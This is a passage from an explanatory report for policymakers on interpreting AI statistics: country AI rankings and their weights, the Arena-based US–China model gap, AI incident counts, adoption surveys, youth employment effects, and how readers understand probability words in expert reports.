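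| Education | 5.7% | 2 | AI degree courses taught in English |
| Public opinion | 5.7% | 3 | Social media posts about AI |
| Diversity | 2.9% | 1 | Balance of men and women among AI workers |

The team first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

rescaled value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, and a weighted average of the eight pillars:

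score = (*W*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *W*<sub>8</sub>*p*<sub>8</sub>) / (*W*<sub>1</sub> + … + *W*<sub>8</sub>)

Here *p* is a country's score on a pillar and *W* is the pillar's weight, from 0 to 10.

The choice of weights can decide who comes first. Suppose an index has only two indicators, investment and skills.

| | Investment | Skills | Score with weights of 70/30 | Score with equal weights |
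|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90 | 40 | 75 | 65 |
| Country B | 60 | 80 | 66 | 70 |

Country A ranks higher whenever investment gets more than about 57% of the total weight. More data about the two countries would not settle whether investment should get that much weight.

Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights for Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, and the team used the median. The weights reflect more than what the four considered important. They thought education mattered a good deal, for example, but gave it only 2 out of 10 because the data covered some countries much better than others. Users can change the weights with sliders on the tool's web page, but the news reports the default ranking.

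### What earns a country points

An indicator's weight in the total score is its share of its pillar multiplied by the pillar's share of the total. In the 2024 edition, having a national AI strategy counted for 4.4 points out of 100, more than notable AI models (3.7) or private investment (3.6). A country either has a strategy or does not, so publishing one earned all 4.4 points, as long as at least one of the 36 countries had none.

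Countries earn points much less easily from investment. China had the second-largest private AI investment in 2023, at $7.8 billion, but the United States had $67.2 billion. If the lowest country had almost none, China's rescaled value was about 12 out of 100, which earned it 0.4 points, about a tenth of what a country got for a strategy document.

Mentions of AI in parliament also helped Britain place third in that edition. Its parliament mentioned AI more often in 2023 than any other country's, which earned Britain the full 2.6 points for that indicator. Britain finished only 1.7 points ahead of India.

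The method measures every country against the leader, so a country can also lose points while its own figures rise. By 2025 China's private investment had risen by 60%, to $12.4 billion, but American investment had more than quadrupled, to $285.9 billion. On the same scale, China's value would fall from about 12 to 4.

Missing data can also distort the ranking. When a country has no figure for an indicator, the team uses the median of the countries that have one. Only 15 of the 36 countries had figures for foundation models (large models that developers adapt for many uses) in 2023. If the other 21 made none, the team still credited each of them with the median number for those 15.

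### How India rose while its score fell

The latest edition, published in November 2025, uses data for 2024. The table compares its scores, as reported by Aigazine, with those of the previous edition.

| Place | 2024 edition (data for 2023) | 2025 edition (data for 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States, 70.06 | United States, 78.60 |
| 2 | China, 40.17 | China, 36.95 |
| 3 | United Kingdom, 27.21 | India, 21.59 |
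| 4 | India, 25.54 | South Korea, 17.24 |
| 5 | United Arab Emirates, 22.72 | United Kingdom, 16.64 |
| 6 | France, 22.54 | Singapore, 16.43 |
| 7 | South Korea, 20.48 | Spain, 16.37 |
| 8 | Germany | United Arab Emirates, 16.06 |

India rose one place although its score fell by four points. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) notes that the scores are not comparable because the team changed the set of indicators.

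The change may also have altered earlier rankings. India Weekly's *India rises to 3rd in Stanford’s 2025 Global AI Vibrancy Ranking* describes a climb of four places since 2023, which would mean that India was seventh that year. The earlier edition ranked it fourth for the same year. The team probably recalculated the 2023 ranking with the new indicators. If so, the new indicators alone lowered India's 2023 rank by three places.

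Places below the top three mean little. Only 1.2 points separate South Korea in fourth place from the United Arab Emirates in eighth, and the team warns that small changes in the weights can move countries in the middle of the table a long way.

### Third in one ranking, 27th in another

In the Government AI Readiness Index 2025 from Oxford Insights, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators to assess how far each government can use AI to benefit the public. Telecomlive's *India’s AI ambition risks outrunning its readiness* attributes India's 27th place to middling governance, regulation and public-sector capability. In Stanford's index, by contrast, India gains from its research, talent and start-ups.

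Stanford's default ranking is based largely on national totals, which helps populous countries such as India. When the team adjusted the 2023 figures for population, Luxembourg came first, Singapore second and the United States third. Stanford's ranking is more useful for judging whether India has a large AI industry, and Oxford's for judging whether its ministries can use AI well.

Stanford ranks China second, and Oxford Insights ranks it eighth, up from 23rd a year earlier. Iida and colleagues think eighth is still too low, because outsiders can see little of what the Chinese government does with AI. It is unclear how much of the 15-place rise reflects real change, because the index also changed. The 2024 edition covered only how ready governments were to use AI in public services, and it averaged 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars, according to UCLA's *Data Critique*. The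 2025 edition covers a new question and has six pillars.

Other countries' ranks also changed a lot that year. Middle East AI News' *Egypt ranks first in Africa for government AI readiness* reports that Egypt climbed 14 places, from 65th to 51st, although its score rose by less than two points. Egypt ranked 51st overall despite coming joint first in the world for policy capacity, with a perfect 100. Policy capacity covers a government's plans and its commitment to them.

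A third index comes from a Chinese state body, the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China. It gives the United States 78.44 points, almost the same as Stanford's score, but it gives China 60.49, compared with Stanford's 36.95. The American lead also moves in opposite directions in the two indices. *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布* (刘, 2026) reports that the lead in the Chinese index shrank from 22 points in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 18 in 2025. In Stanford's index, it grew from 30 points to 42 between the two editions.

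The choice of indicators could explain much of the difference between the two rankings, although readers may naturally suspect national bias. Stanford counts degree courses only if they are taught in English, and Fattorini and colleagues admit that their data on foundation models comes mainly from English-language sources. The Chinese index includes patents per person and activity in open-source projects, and the American lead on both has narrowed sharply. Officials in other countries would do better to compare the indicators they care about than to choose between the two total scores.

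### Ministers and their rankings

Governments tend to quote the ranking that suits them. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), placed India in the second group of countries for AI. According to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, replied that India was clearly in the first group because Stanford ranked it third for AI "penetration", "preparedness" and talent. The Indian government repeated the claim in a Digital India notice, *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI*.

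The reply did not really answer Georgieva. The IMF index assesses how ready countries are to adopt AI, according to Storyboard18, while Stanford's index measures how much AI activity they have and has no pillar for preparedness. Third place is also weak evidence that India belongs in the top group, because its score is 15 points below China's but less than six points above the eighth-place country's.

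In *+14 spots in a year* (December 2025), Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation celebrated the country's rise to 40th in the Oxford index as a sign that it was moving towards global leadership in technology. The ministry did not mention that the index had a new question and method. Oxford Insights replaced the December version of its report in January, so Ukraine's ranking is worth checking against the newer version.

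Oxford Insights has an interest in how governments see the index. Its chief executive writes that the company has supported many governments in their work on AI, so it probably ranks some of its clients. There is no sign that this has changed any country's ranking.

### Where the 2.7% comes from

The 2026 AI Index lists among its main takeaways that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7% ahead in March. This figure compares the Arena ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 (1,503) and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (1,464). The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's rating.

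Visitors to the Arena vote without knowing which two models they are comparing, and they can declare a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the site turns these votes into ratings with a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model. The method finds the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one, and two models that have never been paired can still be compared if a chain of comparisons with other models connects them.

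By the standard Elo formula, a lead of 40 points gives an expected share of votes of

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−40/400</sup>) ≈ 0.56.

The American model should therefore win about 56 of every 100 comparisons with the Chinese model, counting a tie as half a win.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. If the Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000 points, the gap would be 8.4%. Officials should quote the 39 points or the 56% instead.

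The index's figures also do not support the word "closed". In February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 was five points behind the best American model, which means an almost even split of votes. By March 2026 the gap was nearly eight times as wide, which is large for the top of the Arena, where the fifteen best models spanned about 46 points.

It is also unclear whether the lead ever changed hands. According to the takeaway, American and Chinese models have traded first place several times since early 2025, but according to the chart description on the web page for Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), American models have led throughout.

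The number spread despite this. When the official Chinese translation came out in September, *斯坦福《2026人工智能指数报告》* (毛, 2026) summarised the comparison, by then six months old, as a 2.7% gap between the two countries' top models, without mentioning the Arena.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Singh and colleagues also question whether the ratings are fair. They studied records of two million comparisons involving 243 models, and found that the Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to releasing Llama 4 in 2025, and Google tested ten.

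To see how much a company could gain by entering many versions of a model and keeping the highest rating, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so luck alone can explain the difference, but a company that keeps only the best result can still get a higher rating through luck. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a difference of 38 points, which is almost as large as the gap between the United States and China.

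The size of the advantage from entering more versions is less certain. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one summary of their simulation, but about 50 points from twenty versions in the fuller account. The two figures cannot describe the same set-up, since more versions should bring a larger gain.

Companies could also learn from the votes and requests. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. When the researchers trained a model partly on Arena data, its success rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training on Arena data.

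Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study because the site seemed to show one of those models too rarely. They disclose this, and they accept that private testing can be useful. In a policy published in December 2024, the Arena's organisers promised to show models at a consistent rate. In early 2025, however, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, appeared in more than 3.3%.

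The study ended in April 2025, so it is not evidence that anyone inflated the ratings behind the 2.7% figure. Stanford HAI discusses the study in the same chapter as the US–China comparison but leaves the warning out of its list of takeaways.

### The gap on other tests

Stanford HAI's report also gives some scores as percentages, and these show an American lead in both broad knowledge and the use of outside software tools.

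| Measure | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 1,503 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview: 1,464 | 39 points, or 56% of votes |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge), early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91.2% | Qwen3.5: 87.8% | 3.4 percentage points |
| Berkeley Function Calling (software tools), early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: 77.5% | GLM-4.6: 72.4% | 5.1 percentage points |

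Even these gaps can look small or large, depending on whether one compares correct answers or mistakes. On MMLU-Pro, the Chinese model scored 3.4 percentage points lower but made nearly 40% more mistakes.

More recently, Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. This is also a rough measure of the gap between the two countries, because GLM is Chinese and the leading closed models are American. It covers only one field, and a closed Chinese model might do better. But a lag of that length matters when progress is fast. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of cyber task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six to seven months ahead can handle tasks about two and a half times as long.

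The Chinese institute behind the rival index also thinks a gap remains. It finds that American models lead in programming, mathematical reasoning and work as agents, while Chinese models do especially well at generating video. It estimates that leading Chinese models cost, on average, about a quarter as much as similar American ones. A ministry that needs routine translation may care more about price than about a 39-point lead, but one preparing for cyberattacks should pay more attention to the gap in months.

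## Counts of AI incidents, users and lost jobs

Ministers want to know how often AI causes harm in their own countries, how many people use it there and how many jobs have been lost to it. The 2026 AI Index reports that AI incidents rose by 55% in a year, that 88% of organisations use AI, and that employment of young American software developers fell by nearly 20%.

Counts of AI incidents, users and lost jobs are all easy to misread. An official can check these and similar figures by asking what qualifies as a case, what total the cases are out of, and whom the researchers asked.

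### Two databases, two totals

The incident figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It lists 233 cases for 2024 and 362 for 2025. Anyone can submit a case, and editors decide whether AI played a large enough part for it to count. Stanford HAI relies on this database because its records are stable, but warns that checking cases by hand is slow and that English-language media and prominent cases dominate. TIME reporter Booth (2026) notes that reports grew by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, so the increase in 2025 continued a trend.

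Editors also keep adding cases to past years. The 2025 edition of the AI Index gave the same figure of 233 for 2024, so Stanford HAI seems to compare the years fairly, using counts made equally soon after each one ended. Someone who looks up both years in the database today will probably find a different increase.

The OECD's incident monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models from OpenAI then sort the events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident must have led to harm, whether to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. If harm was plausible but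 did not happen, the event is a hazard. A near miss could therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's monitor.

Automated counting also introduces errors. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days and is likely to record later ones as a separate event, so it could count one scandal several times if coverage lasts for weeks. The OECD also changed its method in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older cases, so part of any rise across that date may come from the change. The OECD's explanation gives two different averages for incidents and hazards combined, about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

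A count of incidents also doesn't show how large each one was. In 2025 fraudsters used deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were talking to him privately. A database could record all of these scams as one incident, however many fans sent money.

Even a perfectly consistent count of news reports could not show whether AI had become more dangerous, because three things affect it:

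reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

If use grew by 25% and journalists covered a 24% larger share of the harms, reported incidents would rise by 55% (1.25 × 1.24 = 1.55) with no change in the risk of each use. Use certainly grew. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) puts the share of American adults using generative AI at 46% in late 2024 and 56% a year later, an increase of about a fifth. Nobody has a good figure for the share of harms that journalists report. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sensibly describes changes in the monitor's data as shifts in media coverage.

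A survey can estimate what share of organisations have AI incidents, which a count of incidents alone can't show. In one by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in 2024, and the share was the same in 2025. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents may therefore have become more frequent without spreading beyond the same small part of the economy. The survey left out China, and organisations may not notice or admit to every incident.

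### Reporting duties in EU law

A legal duty to report AI incidents would make the data less dependent on journalists. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* cites American aviation, where the law requires the industry to report incidents.

The EU's AI Act contains two duties to report AI incidents. One has applied since August 2025 to companies that make general-purpose models with systemic risk, which must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these companies.

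The other duty covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants. The provider must tell a national authority about a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to no later than December 2027 for many systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, the duty would produce little data before 2028.

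Once the EU AI Act's reporting duty applies, regulators should hear of cases that no journalist has found. Providers must also register many high-risk systems in an EU database, so officials could compare the number of incidents with the number of systems. But the duty covers only serious harm, and the Act does not oblige authorities to publish each report. The count will also jump when the duty begins, simply because companies will have to start reporting.

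### 88%, 53% and 28.3%

The AI Index's main takeaways include two figures on AI use in the United States. The first is that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and the second, in the same paragraph, is that the United States ranks 24th in the world, at 28.3%. A reader could easily mistake the 53% for a global figure and conclude that Americans use AI about half as much as everyone else.

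The 53% comes from Bick and colleagues' online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. People with jobs answer separate questions about using generative AI at work and outside it, while those without jobs answer one general question. Anyone who answers yes to any question counts as a user, however rarely they use AI. The rate averaged 52.6% across the four surveys of 2025 and had reached 61.8% by the second quarter of 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) reports that only a quarter of users use these tools every day, which would be about 15% of adults.

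The 28.3% figure comes from Microsoft and covers people aged 15 to 64 in the second half of 2025. Microsoft calculated it from data that Windows computers send to the company, although Stanford HAI calls it survey-based. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Microsoft finds the share of regular computer users who visit certain AI sites, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, then adjusts for how many people have a computer and for use on phones.

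The adjustment for phones matters a great deal. Suppose that 18% of a country's people use AI on a computer, and that phones there carry 80% as much internet traffic as computers. Misra and colleagues would estimate that 14.4% use AI on a phone. To avoid counting people twice, they assume that using AI on one device makes someone no more or less likely to use it on the other:

18% + 14.4% − (18% × 14.4%) = 29.8%

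People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone too, as the researchers acknowledge. If everyone who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the total would be only 18%.

Privacy settings also affect the result, because many people, particularly in parts of Europe, stop Windows from sending this data. If the share of people who send it is below average in a country, Misra and colleagues blend that country's result with the global average. For example, if the share is half the average and 30% of the country's computer users visit AI sites, against 15% worldwide, the blended figure would be 22.5%. The measure also excludes AI built into other software, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes. An employee who uses only the assistant inside a word processor would not count.

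The survey is the better guide to the level of AI use in the United States, because it relies on people's own answers and covers more kinds of AI. Microsoft's figures are more useful for comparing countries, since few surveys use the same question in many of them, but a difference of a few places in the ranking means little. In Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the United States had risen to 31.3% and 21st place. The worldwide rate was 17.8%, or a little under a billion people. This is close to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's estimate that over a billion people use conversational AI each week.

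The 88% is the share of respondents to McKinsey's online survey who said that their organisation used AI in at least one business function. A company where only the marketing team uses AI counts as much as one that uses it everywhere. Large companies were heavily represented among the respondents. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents reported using AI agents at scale. The figure for generative AI is uncertain, since Stanford HAI gives it as 79% in the chapter text and 70% in the highlights.

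### Why the Census Bureau found 18%

The US Census Bureau's official business survey gives a far lower rate of AI use than McKinsey's. About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The survey counts every firm equally, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives and gives more weight to firms with more employees. It estimates that 78% of employees work at a firm that uses AI.

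The weighting can matter a lot. For example, suppose 90% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI and 15% of smaller firms do. In the United States, the large firms are only 0.9% of all firms but have 56% of the employees.

Share of firms using AI: 0.009 × 90% + 0.991 × 15% ≈ 16%

Share of employees at those firms: 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 15% ≈ 57%

A minister responsible for small businesses needs the share of firms that use AI. A labour minister may prefer the share of employees who use it, since many people at a firm that uses AI never use it themselves.

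The wording of the question also matters. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Allen found that the measured rate in manufacturing more than doubled. To an official comparing September with December, the change in wording would have looked like a boom in AI use.

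The old question also made American firms seem to use AI less than European ones. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks about use for any purpose, which yields about five times as many users as asking about production alone. The St. Louis Fed researchers applied that ratio to the American rate of 7% in early 2025 and predicted that about 34% of American firms used AI for some purpose. Only half as many reported using it when asked the new question, so the old question's narrow wording explains only part of the gap.

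| Figure | What it measures | Where the data comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | Respondents whose organisation uses AI in at least one function | McKinsey's international online survey, summer 2025 |
| 78% | American employees whose firm uses AI | Executives, November 2025 |
| 53% | Americans aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | Online household survey, average for 2025 |
| 41% | American workers who use generative AI for their job | The same household survey, November 2025 |
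| 28.3% | Americans aged 15 to 64 who use certain AI sites and apps | Microsoft's usage data, second half of 2025 |
| 18% | American firms that use AI in any function | Census Bureau survey with about 20,000 replies per round, December 2025 |

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known estimates of lost jobs concern young Americans in occupations with many tasks that AI can do. The UN panel reports a relative fall in their employment of about 15%, and the AI Index has figures of 16% and nearly 20%. Both index figures come from a 2025 paper by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who used records from the payroll company ADP. The panel's figure probably comes from the same research. All three economists also contributed to the index's chapter on the economy.

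The figure of nearly 20% covers only software developers aged 22 to 25 and compares their number in September 2025 with its peak in 2022. The Stanford HAI takeaway wrongly dates the fall "from 2024", which makes a decline over about three years look much more sudden. Measuring from a peak also gives the largest possible fall, and 2022 came at the end of a hiring boom in technology.

The 16% figure compares jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with those in the least exposed fifth, at the same firm and time. This removes the effect of problems that hit a whole company, such as higher interest rates. The gap depends on changes in both groups, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that were lost. For example, if the most exposed jobs fell from 100 to 92 while the least exposed grew from 100 to 110, the gap would be 16% (92/110 = 0.84), but only 8%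 of the most exposed jobs would have disappeared.

In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put the gap at 19% in a paper whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*. The gap seems to have widened since 2025, but they do not see a general loss of jobs.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI has caused. Stanford HAI cites another study that found conditions in exposed occupations worsening from early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. This is evidence against mass layoffs, but the figures cover workers of all ages and could hide a problem among the young. A separate study of 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms also found a sharp fall in junior employment, mainly because firms hired fewer people, so the decline among young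 workers is fairly well established.

The UN panel's figure of almost no effect in Denmark does not necessarily contradict this, since it may cover workers of all ages. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 8% of a workforce, a 15% fall in their employment would reduce the total by 1.2%, which a study of all ages could easily miss. Denmark's institutions may also protect young workers better, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

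The Banque de France reported in October 2026, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to generative AI than in others since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. A cut in hiring takes time to noticeably reduce the size of a workforce. If an employer of 1,000 people normally hires 100 a year to replace those who leave, a 15% cut in hiring shrinks the workforce by only 1.5% in the first year.

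Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, a November 2026 article on the news site Head Topics. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something other than AI must have contributed to the decline.

| Finding | Workers covered | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
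| United States: nearly 20% fall by September 2025 | Software developers aged 22 to 25 | Their own number at the 2022 peak |
| United States: 16% gap by September 2025 | Ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations | The same ages in the least exposed fifth, at the same firm |
| United States: 19% gap, published August 2026 | Ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs | Their peers |
| France: larger fall in permanent hiring since late 2022 | Young people in exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations |
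| Canada: no broad evidence of a substantial effect on hiring | Workers in general, and young people | Jobs with little exposure |

A briefing that said "AI has cut young people's jobs by 20%" would be misleading because the figure covers only one occupation, is measured from an unusually high number in 2022, and comes from the records of one American payroll company's clients. A labour ministry elsewhere would learn more from its own records of new hires, sorted by age and occupation, if it also looked at jobs AI can hardly do.

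## What officials understand and what governments do with the reports

An accurate figure can mislead an official who interprets it differently from how its author meant it. Climate scientists faced this problem before AI researchers did, and psychologists have tested how people read climate reports. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on the AI reports.

There is also little evidence of what governments do with the reports. Ministers often quote them, but this does not show that the reports changed a decision. The clearest case of experts changing an AI law comes from California, and it involved a report written for that purpose, not one of the regular monitors.

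### What "very likely" means to readers

The IPCC gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the words that way. They showed 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report to 223 volunteers recruited around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. For each sentence, the volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the scientists meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit.

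The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences, and the second could also open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. The third saw the IPCC's figures inside each sentence, next to the word, and the fourth saw narrower ranges in the same place.

A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. The separate table hardly helped. Only 3% of the first group gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of the second group. Putting figures in the sentence itself helped more.

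| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without figures in the sentence | Median answer with figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Even when they were shown the figures, people gave an answer outside the IPCC's definition 41% of the time, compared with 53% without them. Some of the errors at the lower end may come from double negatives in the wording, which are hard to follow whatever the probability. To balance the test, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, one of which stated that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue" to become more frequent.

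The main result has held up in other countries. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of lay people in 24 countries and 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's probability words to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Putting figures beside the words improved understanding and made interpretations more similar across languages, which matters for any report that goes to every government.

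Officials who read every probability phrase as closer to 50% than intended will underrate strong findings and overrate remote dangers. Suppose a safety rule would cost €2 billion and prevent €10 billion of damage. The rule is worth having if the chance of that damage is above 20%. An expert who puts the chance at 5% writes "very unlikely". A minister who sees the 5% would reject the rule, but one who sees only the phrase and reads it as 33%, the median answer when no figures were given, would adopt it.

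Organisations also define the same words differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment that used American intelligence guidelines, under which "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. A security official who applied their own profession's definitions to a climate report could therefore misread it. The EU's food safety authority, EFSA, reports in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* that researchers consistently criticise the use of probability words alone.

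These experiments mainly tested members of the public. Ministers' advisers have more practice with risk but often less time to read, so nobody knows whether they would do better.

### How the AI reports express doubt

The AI reports use calibrated language less than the IPCC does. Bengio and colleagues do not define a scale of probability words in the pages that explain the scope and review process of the International AI Safety Report. They write in their opening list that AI adoption "likely" remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, without saying how sure they are. They also call it "plausible" that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes exclude one another, so by "plausible" they can mean only that they have ruled none of them out.

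Numbers do appear elsewhere, such as the forecasters' estimates of 8% and 20% for a sudden acceleration and METR's confidence intervals. The UN panel instead lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The list shows officials where the panel is unsure, but not how confident the panel is in its other findings.

Copying the IPCC's scale would solve only part of the problem. Budescu and colleagues advise scientists to use probability words mainly for events that they can define precisely, because readers may otherwise disagree about the event as well as the word. "Loss of control" lacks such a definition, since the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel define it differently. Budescu and colleagues also suggest giving a range whose width reflects the strength of the evidence and explaining where the uncertainty comes from, which would be easier to do. The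 range for a disputed AI risk might be very wide, but a minister would at least know that the experts disagree.

### One finding in five forms

Monitors use several formats to reach people who won't read the technical chapters. The table shows how each format presents the finding that, in late 2025, the best AI agents completed half-hour programming tasks in about 80% of attempts. The wording for the key-information box is illustrative, and the rest follows the published documents.

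| Form | How the finding reads | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | Agents can "reliably" complete some coding tasks that take a person about half an hour | One attempt in five fails |
| Key-information box | Agents are improving quickly at programming but still fail at many longer tasks | How quickly, and which tasks |
| Scenario | If progress continues, AI will do many month-long computer tasks by 2030 | How probable this is |
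| Human-time comparison | The 80% time horizon is about 30 minutes | The tasks are tidier than real work, and the people timed were new to them |
| OECD capability level | Problem solving is at level 2 of 5 | The date, the system rated and any progress within a level |

The short summary is the easiest part to repeat, but it leaves out the most important qualifier. A box has room for the qualifier but separates the claim from its evidence, so it can contain a mistake even when the text below is right. One box in the International AI Safety Report understates the growth of compute by a factor of 25, although the text below it is correct.

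Scenarios suit long-term plans because they remind a ministry that it may be wrong about the future. They help little with a decision that has to be made this month. The human-time comparison is probably the best of the five for such decisions, as long as it is reported with the success rate. It is also the easiest to update, since a new test changes one number.

### The OECD's five levels

The OECD designed its AI Capability Indicators for readers without technical training. Its paper *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* argues that benchmark results on their own are unclear to non-experts, and that even researchers do not know how they relate to real tasks. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts therefore built nine scales based on human abilities, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. Each scale runs from level 1, which covers problems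 that AI solved long ago, to level 5, where AI can do everything that people can do in that area.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rated AI at level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge, learning and memory as of November 2024. It rated AI at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, handling objects and robotic intelligence.

The scales cover social and physical skills that most benchmarks ignore. Human abilities change little, so the top of each scale should stay fixed while AI improves. An education ministry deciding what to teach might learn more from the scales than from a score on a programming test.

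But officials can easily misread the single digit. Each rating describes the best AI in one field, so the nine ratings do not describe one product. Creativity gets a 3 because of systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program from 2017 that plays board games, while the OECD's experts consider chatbots typical of level 2. The language rating does refer to chatbots, and its short description includes "advanced logical and social reasoning ability". But according to the commentary below it, chatbots struggle with robust reasoning.

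The rule for awarding a level also varies. The overview requires a system to have "most aspects" of the ability described, whereas the chapter on method requires "all aspects". The difference could decide a borderline case such as language, where the experts placed chatbots exactly on the border between levels 2 and 3.

The bigger problem now is that the ratings are old. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026 but does not appear to have published one. Its experts rated problem solving at level 2 partly because early reasoning models were still too brittle. METR's 50% time horizon has grown roughly twentyfold since April 2025, so that rating is almost certainly too low today. The ratings for robots may be less outdated, since the 2026 AI Index found that robots still failed at most household tasks.

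### Being cited and changing a decision

Governments take notice of the reports. Two ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which its organisers planned to showcase at the India AI Impact Summit. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, called it "an essential tool for policymakers". Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, wrote that it should help countries shape their national strategies. Neither named a decision that an earlier edition had changed. Vaishnaw also wrote that the edition reviews the concentration of power, although the table of contents lists no section on that subject.

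There seems to be no public evidence that any delegation changed its position at the summit because of the report. The same is true of the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July. The UN panel had published its preliminary report days earlier, which left governments little time to read it or revise their instructions to diplomats.

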